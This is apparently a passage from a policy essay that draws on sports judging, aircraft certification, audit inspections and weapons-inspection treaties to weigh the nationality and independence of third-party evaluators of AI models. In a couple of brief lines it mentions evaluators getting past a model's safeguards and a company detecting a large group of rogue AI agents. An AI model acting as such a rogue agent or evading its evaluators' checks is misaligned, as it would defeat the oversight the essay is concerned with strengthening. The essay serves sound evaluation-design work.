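Hiding the developer's name offers only limited help. An evaluator running the tests will usually know whose model it is, but the name can be hidden from the people who grade the model's answers. Judging by the medical abstracts, this might reduce deference to a famous company. The physics study gives little reason to expect that it would also reduce bias based on nationality.

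Affiliation bias could well be worse in AI evaluation than in scientific peer review. Until 2014, PLOS ONE let authors suggest reviewers, and when a former co-author reviewed a paper, its authors had suggested that person more than half the time. The editor still made the final choice, whereas an AI developer usually chooses its own evaluators, some of which employ its former staff.

If the biases found in peer review are even roughly the same size in AI evaluation, replacing an American evaluator with a foreign one staffed by the developer's former employees would remove the home-country bias but leave the larger affiliation bias. Keeping those employees off their old company's models would only partly help, because reviewers at PLOS ONE favoured even the co-authors of their co-authors. A second evaluator would add more if its staff had trained and worked with different people from the first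 evaluator's staff, which is more likely, but not certain, if it comes from another country.

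## Neutral umpires and national bias among sports judges

Until 1994, both on-field umpires in Test cricket, the five-day game between national teams, normally came from the host country. The International Cricket Council (ICC), the sport's governing body, then required one of them to be neutral, meaning from neither team's country, and in 2002 it required both to be neutral. Economists have compared umpires' decisions under all three arrangements.

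### Leg before wicket

The comparison uses only "leg before wicket" (LBW) decisions. A batter is out if the bowler's ball hits the three wooden stumps behind them. If it hits the batter's leg first, the umpire can give the batter out LBW after judging that the ball would otherwise have hit the stumps. The umpire has only a few seconds to decide.

In *Home bias in officiating*, Sacheti, Gregory-Smith and Paton (2015) counted leg-before-wicket (LBW) dismissals in 1,000 Test cricket matches played between 1986 and 2012. Visiting batters might be dismissed this way more often because they don't know the local conditions, so a gap between home and visiting teams doesn't prove bias. Sacheti and colleagues adjusted for the teams, the host country, the umpires' experience and the length of each innings (a team's turn to bat). They also assumed that familiar conditions help the home team equally whoever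 umpires. Under that assumption, if the home team's advantage shrinks when neutral umpires take over, the reduction is due to home umpires having favoured their own country's team.

| Umpires | Tests | LBWs per innings, home team | LBWs per innings, visitors | Home advantage after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two home | 206 | 1.32 | 1.57 | 0.284 fewer LBWs |
| One home, one neutral | 348 | 1.28 | 1.42 | 0.134 fewer |
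| Two neutral | 446 | 1.46 | 1.47 | 0.083 fewer (could be chance) |

With two home umpires, the home team escaped about one LBW every three or four innings. Sacheti and colleagues describe this as roughly one every innings, but their own estimate doesn't support that. Replacing both umpires with neutrals reduced the home team's advantage by about 0.2 LBWs per innings, or roughly one decision every two or three matches, since a team bats at most twice in a Test.

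Crowd pressure does not explain the pattern well. Crowds are largest early in a Test, but home umpires favoured their own side most in the last two innings, when a decision is most likely to settle the match. The home team had almost 30% fewer LBWs than the visitors in those innings. The gap was about 11% in the first two innings, which could be due to chance.

An earlier study by Ringrose, with data up to 2004, measured LBWs as a share of all dismissals and found no clear effect of neutral umpires. Sacheti and colleagues object that an umpire who refuses LBWs also lowers the total number of dismissals, which hides part of the bias. When they used Ringrose's measure, the advantage still shrank with each neutral umpire, but none of the estimates was statistically clear.

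In 2002 the ICC also began choosing umpires from an Elite Panel, and in 2004 it dropped three of the panel's original eight members. Broadcasters had started showing computer predictions of the ball's path in 2001. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better umpires and closer scrutiny rather than from the change in nationality. The fall after 1994 came before both changes, but judging by the study's margins of error, that fall alone could be due to chance.

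### Home umpires return with video review

In 2020 the pandemic made it hard for umpires to travel, so the ICC let home umpires take charge again. Teams could already challenge decisions under the Decision Review System, in which a third umpire off the field consults ball-tracking cameras and overturns clear mistakes. If the ball's predicted path falls within the system's margin of error, the original decision stands as "umpire's call". The ICC raised each team's limit on failed challenges from two to three per innings. According to ESPNcricinfo's *Non-neutral umpires, other Covid-19 regulations to remain in place until July*, the extra challenge was meant to remove any perception of bias.

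In the first Test under these rules, England played the West Indies at home. Video reviews overturned five decisions, and Wisden reports that all five went in favour of the West Indies. The English umpires' clear mistakes had therefore all helped England, but this could easily happen by chance in a single match.

*Can Awareness Reduce (and Reverse) Identity-Driven Bias in Judgement?* (Chowdhury, Jewell and Singleton, 2024) compares 63 cricket Tests played during the pandemic, nearly all with two home umpires, with 90 earlier Tests that had two neutral umpires. Teams could challenge decisions in both periods. Under neutral umpires, home batters had 26% fewer leg-before-wicket dismissals than visiting batters. Under home umpires, the gap was about 5%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that home umpires knew their predecessors had favoured the home side,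 felt watched, and overcompensated.

The evidence for overcompensation is weak. The change in the gap is significant only at the 10% level, and not once the analysis accounts for the number of reviews. The ICC had also banned players from polishing the ball with saliva, which may have reduced home bowlers' skill in local conditions. The safer reading is that home umpires showed no detectable favour to their own side when their decisions could be checked on camera.

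The 26% gap also casts doubt on the earlier study's assumption that home advantage in LBWs stayed constant from 1986 to 2012. That gap, under neutral umpires, is wider than the 19% gap that Sacheti and colleagues found under two home umpires, so home advantage evidently changes a good deal for reasons unrelated to the umpires' nationality. Neutral umpires probably did reduce bias in cricket, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

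Video review did not end complaints of bias. SA Cricket Magazine reports that Bangladesh accused two home umpires of bias during a 2022 tour of South Africa, after several close calls went against it. The ICC brought back one neutral umpire per Test from May 2022, according to The Hindu's *Does the presence of neutral umpires mitigate bias in cricket?*. Visiting teams may want a neutral umpire even when nobody can measure any bias.

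Outsiders can check some AI results in a similar way, by repeating a public test on an open-weight model. A judgement that a company would notice a large group of rogue agents is more like an umpire's call.

### Vote trading in figure skating

Figure skating panels draw judges from several countries, so they already satisfy something like an inclusion rule. This did not prevent a scandal at the 2002 Olympics, where five judges allegedly agreed in advance to place a Russian pair first, although most observers thought a Canadian pair had skated better. The French judge said that her national federation had pressed her to support the Russians in exchange for a vote for a French couple in ice dancing. She later withdrew the statement.

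Zitzewitz (2012) reports in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* that judges in the two seasons up to the scandal marked their compatriots 0.45 standard deviations higher than the rest of the panel did. A standard deviation here is the typical spread of the judges' marks for one performance.

That figure leaves out most of the benefit. When a skater had a compatriot on the panel, the other judges also gave higher marks than they gave the same skater at other events, and this accounted for 70–75% of the total gain. The studies of peer review treated reviewers from other countries as the fair standard. That method would have missed the vote trading in figure skating because the foreign judges were part of it.

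Judges also favoured competitors from other countries in their bloc. One bloc consisted of Canada, Germany, Italy and the United States, and the other of France, Poland, Russia and Ukraine. Zitzewitz found this pattern even after excluding the disputed Olympic event. France's grouping with Russia suggests that a country's formal alliances are an unreliable guide to its evaluators' loyalties.

Two governments that test each other's AI models could make a similar bargain, each writing a mild report in the hope of receiving one. There is no evidence that any have done so, but the possibility makes agreement between two evaluators less reassuring when each wants something from the other's government.

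### Hiding which judge gave which mark

After the scandal, the International Skating Union (ISU) stopped revealing which judge had given which mark. It reasoned that judges who had promised a vote could then break the promise in secret. The change also prevented outsiders from seeing which judges favoured which skaters.

Zitzewitz could no longer compare individual judges, so he compared each skater's marks at events with and without a compatriot on the panel:

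s = bj + a + n + e

Here s is the panel's mark for a performance, a is the skater's usual quality, n is how generous the judging was in that round, and e is chance. The term j is 1 if a compatriot sat on the panel and 0 otherwise, so b is the total benefit of having a compatriot there, including any gain from vote trading.

On a 12-point scale, the bias estimate b rose from 0.053 to 0.064 after the ISU hid the judges' marks, an increase of about 20%. Chance could easily explain the rise. But the average panel had grown from about eight judges to eleven, which should have diluted one judge's influence, so the reform shows no sign of having worked. Journals that hid authors' names did not clearly reduce country bias either, though they hid the identity of the people being judged rather than that of the judges.

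A new scoring system then gave each jump and spin a fixed value for difficulty. A compatriot on the panel made no detectable difference to a skater's difficulty score, but did raise the marks that judges gave at their own discretion. This makes it unlikely that skaters simply performed better in front of a compatriot. There were still signs of trading, because a compatriot on the panel for a different discipline at the same event, such as ice dancing for a pairs skater, raised marks about a quarter as much as one on the skater's own panel.

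Zitzewitz concedes that his method cannot show whose marks were right. A judge from the skater's own country might be inflating the score or correcting an unfair bias against the skater. Zitzewitz still favours publishing each judge's marks, because anyone can then look for bias, whereas a single internal monitor is easier to capture. Readers of the joint British and American report on Kimi K3 cannot look for bias in this way.

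### Who appoints the judges

Ski jumping also uses judges from several countries but appoints them differently. *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014) finds that the sport's international federation chooses the Olympic judges and tends to pick the least biased, whereas skating's national federations chose their own judges and tended to pick the most biased. A ski jumping judge who wants to go to the Olympics therefore has a reason to be fair, while a skating judge had a reason to please the federation at home.

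Zitzewitz also found that when a ski jumper had a compatriot on the panel, the other judges slightly lowered their marks, which cancelled the advantage. *Ski Jumping Judging Bias* (2022) quotes a later study of about 15,000 jumps between 2010 and 2017. Judges again favoured compatriots, especially judges from more corrupt countries, but their colleagues did not mark those jumpers differently. A panel may therefore need a formal rule to offset its members' favouritism.

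One such rule is to drop the highest and lowest marks. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, studied 29,383 marks in freeski halfpipe, in which skiers perform tricks in a channel of snow. Until 2018 the sport averaged the marks of five judges. It then moved to six or seven judges and dropped the highest and lowest marks. Before the change, judges gave compatriots 0.365 points more out of 100 than their colleagues gave for the same run. Afterwards the difference was 0.125 points, which could be due to chance.

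The fall could also be due to chance. In men's finals, favouritism fell from 0.635 points to 0.105, a large and statistically clear drop, but in women's finals it hardly changed. An automatic alert for unusually large gaps between judges' marks was introduced soon after the new rule and may have contributed. Publicity may have contributed too, since the official results showed which marks the sport had dropped. Skating's reformed system also dropped extreme marks but hid which judges had given them, and the benefit of having a compatriot judge did not fall.

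Dropping the extreme scores would work poorly for AI evaluation. Few models have enough evaluators for it, and the extreme result may be the one that matters. Every judge in a halfpipe final watches the same run, whereas one AI evaluator may find a way past a model's safeguards that five others missed. Discarding that finding would make the report less accurate.

### Foreign evaluators and neutral ones

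Cricket's rule required a neutral umpire to come from a country not playing in the match. When England played Australia, an Australian umpire would not have counted as neutral, despite being foreign to England. An inclusion rule for AI might accept a Chinese evaluator of an American model, even though Chinese developers compete with American ones.

Sport offers some evidence that rivals can be too harsh. *National bias in international sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) reviews research on judges who mark down athletes competing against their compatriots or athletes from hostile countries. Zitzewitz found that skaters from the eastern bloc received lower marks when more western judges sat on the panel, though again he couldn't tell which judges were wrong. A neutral AI evaluator would have to come from a country with no leading developer and no strong stake in the American or Chinese ones.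 Kenya might qualify more easily than Britain, but Kenya's institute has no documented record of running models in the network's joint tests.

Cricket could apply a strict nationality rule because many countries had qualified umpires. When the pandemic limited the ICC mostly to home umpires, the average combined experience of the umpiring pair fell from 102 Tests to 64. A nationality rule for AI evaluators would draw on a much smaller pool of qualified people.

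A neutral umpire also needs no access to secrets. The umpire sees roughly what the television audience sees, so the host country loses nothing by letting a foreigner watch. Neutrality cost the ICC mainly travel and salaries, and the ICC never had to consider whether an umpire might leave with dangerous information.

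## Foreign checks on aircraft regulators and company auditors

Aviation and company auditing are closer to AI evaluation than cricket umpiring is, because anyone who checks an airliner's design or a company's accounts has to read confidential documents. In aviation, most countries rely on the home regulator's approval of a new aircraft, and they did so with the Boeing 737 MAX until two of the planes crashed. In company auditing, American inspectors visit audit firms abroad. Some governments refused to let them in, which allowed economists to compare audits with and without a foreign check. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat changed who chose and paid the auditors but not where they came from.

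### Boeing staff who approved Boeing's work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designed in the United States. American law lets it delegate some of the checks to qualified people outside the agency, and at Boeing those people are the company's own employees. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA asked a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, including China's, to review how this delegation had worked. The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme.

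The FAA at first delegated about 40% of the 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing's unit and later added more, including safety documents for the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). This software can tilt a surface on the tail to push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing designed MCAS for high-speed turns, then extended it to low speeds during flight tests and let it tilt the surface farther. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots fought to raise it.

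Boeing assumed that a pilot would notice such a fault and respond within four seconds, during which the tail surface would move only a little over one degree. The assumption followed FAA guidance, part of which dated from the 1960s, but the panel found no studies to support that guidance. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Four Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of this test. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

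The committee's staff concluded that the crashes resulted partly from "regulatory capture" at the FAA. Their evidence included a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. FAA managers had also overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, for example on protecting the 787 against lightning. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of respondents believed the agency would not act on safety concerns, and 43% thought it delegated too much to industry.

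The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report without the Republicans, and the unhappiest employees may be more likely to answer surveys of this kind. Still, the multinational panel also found signs of undue pressure and reported that Boeing's procedures discouraged its certification staff from talking directly to FAA engineers.

Capture explains only part of the failure, because the FAA also lacked information. In March 2016, Boeing managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS. Within hours, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The multinational panel found that some FAA staff had heard of MCAS but that Boeing had scattered the details across many documents and meetings. Officials of any nationality could have missed the danger under those conditions.

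Most aviation authorities delegate, and the panel considered the practice safe when the regulator has enough staff and stays closely involved. It believed that more FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have produced a safer design.

The American inquiry was the harsher of the two and much better informed. The House committee obtained about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others over 18 months. The multinational panel had two weeks with the certification documents that Boeing held, and it could not judge whether the design suited maintenance crews because none of its members had the expertise. A domestic body with legal powers and a political reason to embarrass the regulator can be a tougher critic than foreign reviewers.

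### Why Europe relied on the FAA

Boeing applied to both the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for approval of the 737 MAX in June 2012. Under a US-EU agreement, EASA concentrated on features flagged as new and on differences between American and European rules, rather than repeating the FAA's work. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) describes close scrutiny of the new engines, spoilers and cockpit displays, but states that nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS to the agency as new or critical. EASA approved the aircraft in March 2017, the same month as the FAA.

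Regulators rely on each other because they lack the staff to do otherwise. Patrick Ky, then EASA's executive director, told the European Parliament that it was "simply impossible" for his staff of 800 to examine in detail every software analysis by the manufacturers they supervised.

EASA's limited review also missed faults in areas it did examine. Before first approving the 737 MAX, EASA looked at how Boeing had applied the rules on electrical wiring and how pilots would handle unreliable airspeed readings. After the crashes, it found that some of the tail's control wiring broke those rules and that the procedure for unreliable airspeed overloaded pilots.

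EASA still relied on the FAA after the first crash. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX fell into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Nine days later the FAA told airlines to give pilots a procedure for dealing with the fault, and EASA adopted the instruction the same day. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people.

### The order of the groundings

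China's regulator grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the day after the second crash, and Indonesia's did so about nine hours later. The FAA announced the same day that the aircraft remained fit to fly. EASA suspended flights on 12 March, as did Britain, India, Australia and Singapore. Canada followed on 13 March, and the United States grounded the aircraft later that day.

This sequence fits the idea that a home regulator favours a national manufacturer, especially as Boeing's chief executive had phoned President Trump to assure him that the aircraft was safe. But Canada waited almost as long, and its transport minister had said on 12 March that he would fly on the 737 MAX himself. The FAA also said it had no evidence from the crashes to justify acting.

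The countries that moved first had interests too. China was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a competing airliner, and Europe is the home of Airbus, Boeing's main rival. These interests may have made it easier to ground an American aircraft. EASA's lack of direct access to the accident investigation gave it another reason for caution. The foreign regulators were right, but a rival's readiness to act would also produce more false alarms.

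### What Europe then checked for itself

In September 2019 Ky gave the European Parliament four conditions for the aircraft's return to service, according to the aviation news service AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019). EASA would approve every design change itself, without delegating any to the FAA. It would also review safety-critical systems that the agreement with the United States had left to the Americans, a demand Ky described as "not very popular with our American colleagues". The other two conditions were a complete understanding of both accidents and adequate training for pilots. Ky expected other countries to want a second opinion on the FAA's decision too, and said this had not been the case a year earlier.

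About 20 specialists worked on the review for about 20 months, according to EASA (2020). If they worked on it full-time, that would be about 33 person-years for one aircraft that the agency had already approved. By the time Ky spoke, the specialists had reviewed more than 500 documents and actions and were holding two or three online meetings a week with Boeing.

According to EASA's report, the wider review produced several findings beyond MCAS. Damage to one bundle of wires could have made the tail surface move without a command, much as it had in the accidents, so Boeing had to separate the wires. When EASA's pilots simulated failures, some results differed from those Boeing had recorded as expected. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would notice certain autopilot faults within half a second. EASA doubled that to one second in the European flight manual, which raised the minimum height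 for using the autopilot. EASA also banned a type of approach that needs very precise navigation, because its tests did not fully support Boeing's case for allowing it.

This account comes from EASA, which had a reputation to repair. The FAA, Canada and Brazil were reviewing the aircraft at the same time, in cooperation with EASA, so nobody can say how many of these faults would have remained without EASA's review. EASA also depended on Boeing for a simulator, and the pandemic limited its pilots' access to it. For one type of failure, EASA relied partly on tests by the other regulators.

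EASA does not seem to have used the review to protect Airbus. It cleared the 737 MAX in January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA. Chinese airlines did not resume flying it until January 2023, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of that delay was due to safety concerns.

Ky also told the parliament that a similar failure of delegation "would not happen in our system". EASA delegates too, using what he called a very structured method, but no comparable inquiry has tested his claim.

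### American inspectors at foreign audit firms

A listed company hires and pays an outside firm to audit its accounts, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. The board's inspectors re-examine a sample of each audit firm's work. An investor in New York who buys shares in a Chinese or German company usually depends on an auditor in that country, so the board registers and inspects foreign firms as well. *PCAOB international inspections* explains that every registered firm, American or not, must follow the board's rules and faces inspection every year or every three years. By the end of 2012, the board had registered 911 foreign firms.

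China and several European countries refused to let the inspectors in. InsuranceNewsNet's *PCAOB International Inspections* attributes the refusals to legal conflicts and sovereignty. An auditor's working papers can contain personal data that European law protects, or information that China treats as a state secret. A government may also object on principle to foreign officials examining firms on its territory. Clifford Chance's *The PCAOB's International Focus* (2020) records a 2020 warning from American regulators that the lack of inspections in China posed significant risks to investors.

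Because of these refusals, the board could inspect the auditors of only some foreign companies listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared those auditors with the ones the board could not inspect. Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so the study used signs of a tougher auditor, such as more frequent warnings that a company might fail or that its financial controls were weak. The auditors open to inspection did better on these measures whether or not their own country had an audit regulator, so the American inspections seem to have added something that local oversight had not supplied.

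Countries that refuse inspectors may differ from the rest in other ways that affect audits. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, came closer to isolating the effect of inspections. They studied companies from 55 countries that had no American listing, whose audits the board had no reason to examine. Some of their auditors had registered with the board because of other clients. After the board first inspected one of these firms, the quality of its audits for the unlisted companies rose above that of registered firms not yet inspected. The inspections therefore seem to have changed how the firms worked in general, not only how they handled audits that American inspectors might examine.

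An earlier version of the study, Raman (2015), *Does the PCAOB's International Inspection Program Improve Audit Quality*, also compared registered firms, which had signed up to the American rules, with unregistered ones. Registered firms produced better audits, but only in countries whose governments allowed inspections. Agreeing to follow a foreign standard apparently had little effect unless inspectors could check compliance.

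Inspections may take longer to change outsiders' beliefs than to improve the reports themselves. Shroff, who studied the programme from its start in 2005, describes companies' reports improving in quality first and gaining credibility only later. *Do U.S. Investors Value Foreign Component Auditors?* cites other research in which inspections abroad increased investors' confidence.

None of these studies shows that the inspectors' nationality caused the improvement. The board is well funded, can punish firms and has no commercial tie to the companies, and a domestic inspector with those advantages might have done as well. The board inspects American firms by the same method, so Congress evidently did not think an inspector had to be foreign. Foreign checkers also have weaknesses. Among Chinese companies listed in America, the smaller mainland and Hong Kong audit firms seem to have done better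 work than American firms without a Chinese affiliate, probably because the local firms knew their clients better.

### How the board got into China

By the end of 2021, mainland China and Hong Kong were the only places where the board said it could not inspect auditors. Congress had passed a law in December 2020 that would ban a company's shares from American exchanges if the board could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. The ban would have affected some of China's largest companies, including Alibaba.

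In August 2022 the Chinese authorities signed an agreement with the board that let its inspectors choose which firms and audits to examine without consulting Beijing, see complete working papers and interview staff. More than 30 inspectors then spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong testing whether China would keep to these terms. The board announced in December that it had obtained full access for the first time.

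The inspectors examined eight audits by two firms, the mainland Chinese member of KPMG and the Hong Kong member of PwC. They found serious deficiencies in seven. The board called this unacceptable but said high deficiency rates were unsurprising at a first inspection, so the figures don't prove that Chinese auditors were worse than others had been at their first inspections.

The board could still reverse its finding whenever China obstructed an inspection, and in December 2022 Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two. China's concession also shows how much pressure it can take to get access for a foreign checker. Negotiation had failed for more than a decade before the United States threatened to close its stock exchanges to Chinese companies. AISI had no such threat to make when the White House held up its access to new models in September 2026.

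### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat requires many industrial plants to commission a yearly pollution audit. As with company accounts, the plant normally chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, in which they randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a different arrangement.

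For those plants, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of a payment from the plant.
- A separate technical team went back and measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely the original readings matched these back-checks.

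Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. The back-checks showed that the true share was 59%, so the auditors had passed at least 52 of every 59 plants over the limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which honest measurement errors would not explain.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. They had apparently been able to do this all along, and did so once they could no longer count on a false report.

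Both groups used local auditors, so nationality could not explain the difference. This does not mean nationality is irrelevant, since the researchers never varied it. Each plant in the new system got random assignment, the central fund, the back-checks and the accuracy pay together, so how much each contributed to the improvement is unknown. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than most judgements about AI risk, since a second team can put a probe in the same chimney.

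### Nationality, payment and the second look

The table sets the cases side by side. "First checker" means whoever did the original certification or audit.

| Setting | Who employed or paid the first checker | Second look | Was the second checker foreign? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX before the crashes | Boeing, for delegated work | EASA, mainly on features flagged as new | Yes | Both regulators approved an unsafe design |
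| 737 MAX after the crashes | Boeing, for delegated work | EASA, on the whole flight control system | Yes | More faults found, extra limits in Europe |
| Audit firms open to the PCAOB | The audited company | American inspectors | Yes | Better audits |
| Audit firms closed to the PCAOB | The audited company | Local regulator, if any | No | Weaker audits |
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | No routine re-measurement | No | 7% of plants reported over the limit, 59% actually over |
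| Gujarat, new system | A central fund | Random back-checks | No | False passes 80% less likely |

In all three fields, checks were weakened because the people doing them were paid or employed by the company. The strongest evidence that correcting this helps comes from Gujarat, where plants were randomly assigned to the new system. The aviation evidence points the same way but is less conclusive, because Boeing's certification staff faced pressure from their employer and also worked under an overstretched regulator. Foreign inspections improved company audits even though the companies still paid their auditors, so a good second check can offset some of the harm from a conflict of interest.

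The second checker has to be free to choose what it examines. Before the 737 MAX crashes, EASA depended on others to tell it what was new about the aircraft, and they did not adequately inform it about MCAS. The Gujarat team picked readings at random, and the PCAOB insisted on choosing which files it inspected in China. An AI evaluator that tests only the risks a developer points out would be in EASA's original position, regardless of its staff's nationality.

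The evidence that the first checkers failed because of their nationality is weaker. The FAA was slow to ground an American aircraft, but Canada was slow to ground it too, and the Gujarat auditors passed polluters in their own state for money rather than out of patriotism. Local ties may have weakened audits abroad, but a shortage of resources would explain Lamoreaux's results equally well.

Nationality matters more for who can do the second review. The United States has only one agency that certifies aircraft, so a second regulator with the power to refuse the 737 MAX had to come from abroad. The FAA managers who overruled their own experts on the 787 could also have overruled an internal inspector who repeated the tests, but they had no authority over EASA.

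EASA and the PCAOB also had leverage over companies that refused their requests, because Boeing needed to sell aircraft in Europe and Chinese companies wanted American investors. A regulator in a small market could ask for the same documents but might not have that leverage. The Lion Air crash killed 189 people in Indonesia, but when Boeing prepared the aircraft's return, the regulators that worked alongside the FAA were those of Europe, Canada and Brazil, each home to a large aircraft manufacturer.

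## Nationality rules for weapons inspectors

Weapons inspectors lack the market leverage that EASA and the PCAOB had. They get in through treaties, often between governments that expect each other to cheat. Negotiators reached nearly opposite answers on whose citizens could enter a chemical plant or a missile base. Under New START, a nuclear arms treaty, Russian officers inspected American missile bases, but under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a Russian cannot join the team for a surprise inspection that Russia demands.

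### Who may inspect whom

The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own permanent inspectorate. A member state that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection" of a particular site, and the head of the inspectorate picks the team. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, no "national of the requesting State Party or the inspected State Party" may be on the team. The text gives no reason, but a citizen of the accused state might overlook a violation, and a citizen of the accusing state might exaggerate one or collect unrelated secrets. The accusing state can send an observer, who is not part of the team.

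The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has an identical rule in its inspection protocol, which the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998) reproduces. A team of up to 40 people would search as much as 1,000 square kilometres for signs of a nuclear explosion. Member governments nominate many of the inspectors, and the rule excludes only the two governments with the most at stake. The treaty has never entered into force, and its inspectors have only practised. Open Nuclear Network (2024) mentions one past exercise and another planned for 2025.

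The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Its model agreement, in a copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, does not bar inspectors by nationality, but it requires the agency to "secure the consent of the State to the designation of Agency inspectors". The director general proposes a named official, and the state has 30 days to reply. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of slides on the agency, covers this under the heading "Inspectors are approved by the inspected".

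New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until it expired in February 2026. Its inspectors "must be citizens of the inspecting Party", according to an article-by-article analysis on the website of the International Panel on Fissile Materials. The first START treaty, signed in 1991, had the same rule, according to the text kept by the Federation of American Scientists. Under New START, each side could list up to 300 inspectors. The other side could reject an inspector only if the person faced criminal charges on its territory, had been convicted or expelled, or had broken the inspection rules.

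| Regime | Nationality rule | When the inspected state can reject an inspector | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspections | No nationals of the accusing or accused state | At any time with 30 days' notice, but not after notification of an inspection | US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site |
| Nuclear test ban treaty, on-site inspections | No nationals of the accusing or accused state | At any time with 30 days' notice, but not after notification of an inspection | Government of Canada |
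| IAEA safeguards | None, but the state must consent to each inspector | At any time | Federation of American Scientists |
| New START | Only citizens of the inspecting side | Only for criminal charges, a conviction, an expulsion or an earlier breach of the rules | International Panel on Fissile Materials |

These rules reflect who had to believe the inspectors' findings. Under New START, the American and Russian governments had to believe them, and each trusted its own inspectors most. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention also has to persuade the other member states, which might discount a report by the accusing country's citizens.

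### The power to reject inspectors

A government that can reject any individual inspector can impose a nationality rule of its own. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors. The IAEA (2023) described them as among its most experienced, with unique knowledge of enrichment technology, which can turn uranium into bomb material. Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023) reports that Iran had removed about a third of the core group assigned to the country. The reason Iran's foreign ministry gave was retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, not anything the inspectors had done.

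The agreement gave Iran the right to reject inspectors. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate* notes that states may do this, though the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, called Iran's use of the right "unprecedented". Under the model agreement, he can refer repeated refusals to the agency's board of governors. The board took no action against Iran when it met that November.

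The chemical weapons and test ban treaties make this tactic harder. According to *General Rules of Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, every member receives a list of inspectors in advance. A state that does not object within 30 days accepts everyone on the list. It can object to an inspector later, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days, and a state that already knows an inspection is coming cannot remove anyone from that team. A government can therefore refuse inspectors it distrusts, but not in response to a particular inspection.

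The White House made its request about AISI around when OpenAI and Anthropic launched new models. If a treaty had put AISI on such a list, Washington would have had to object at least a month earlier, before anyone knew what the tests might find.

### Managed access

Inspectors looking for chemical weapons may have to enter a factory full of trade secrets or a military base with secrets of its own. "Managed access" lets the state hide those secrets while it answers the accusation. In a challenge inspection the main steps are as follows:

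1. The accusing state names the site and explains its suspicion. The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team is due to land.
2. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the accused state must start recording the vehicles that leave the site, which makes it harder to drive evidence away. The two sides may argue about the site's boundary, but the team must get inside within 108 hours of landing.
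3. Staff at the site brief the team and point out equipment, documents and areas that they consider sensitive and unrelated to chemical weapons. The team then writes an inspection plan, and the state can suggest changes.
4. The state protects what is sensitive. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the analysis of samples to whether certain chemicals are present. It can also limit the team to a set number of buildings, as long as the inspectors choose which ones.
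5. For everything it has covered or closed off, the state must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that it is not hiding a violation. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

A state may not use these secrecy protections to conceal a breach. The team's final report assesses how far the state cooperated, and other governments can draw their own conclusions if it refused access.

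The test ban treaty gives the inspected state more control. It can declare up to 50 square kilometres of restricted sites, 5% of the largest area a team may search. Inspectors can look in from the edge, but they may enter only if they show that they cannot do their job from outside. The state can keep photographs of sensitive places that have nothing to do with the inspection. It makes the final decision on access, but if it refuses, it must offer another way to answer the inspectors' question.

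New START had stricter limits on what inspectors could record. They could measure a missile, but only their hosts could photograph it. Inspectors spoke to base staff through official escorts, and the hosts could examine all the equipment the inspectors brought.

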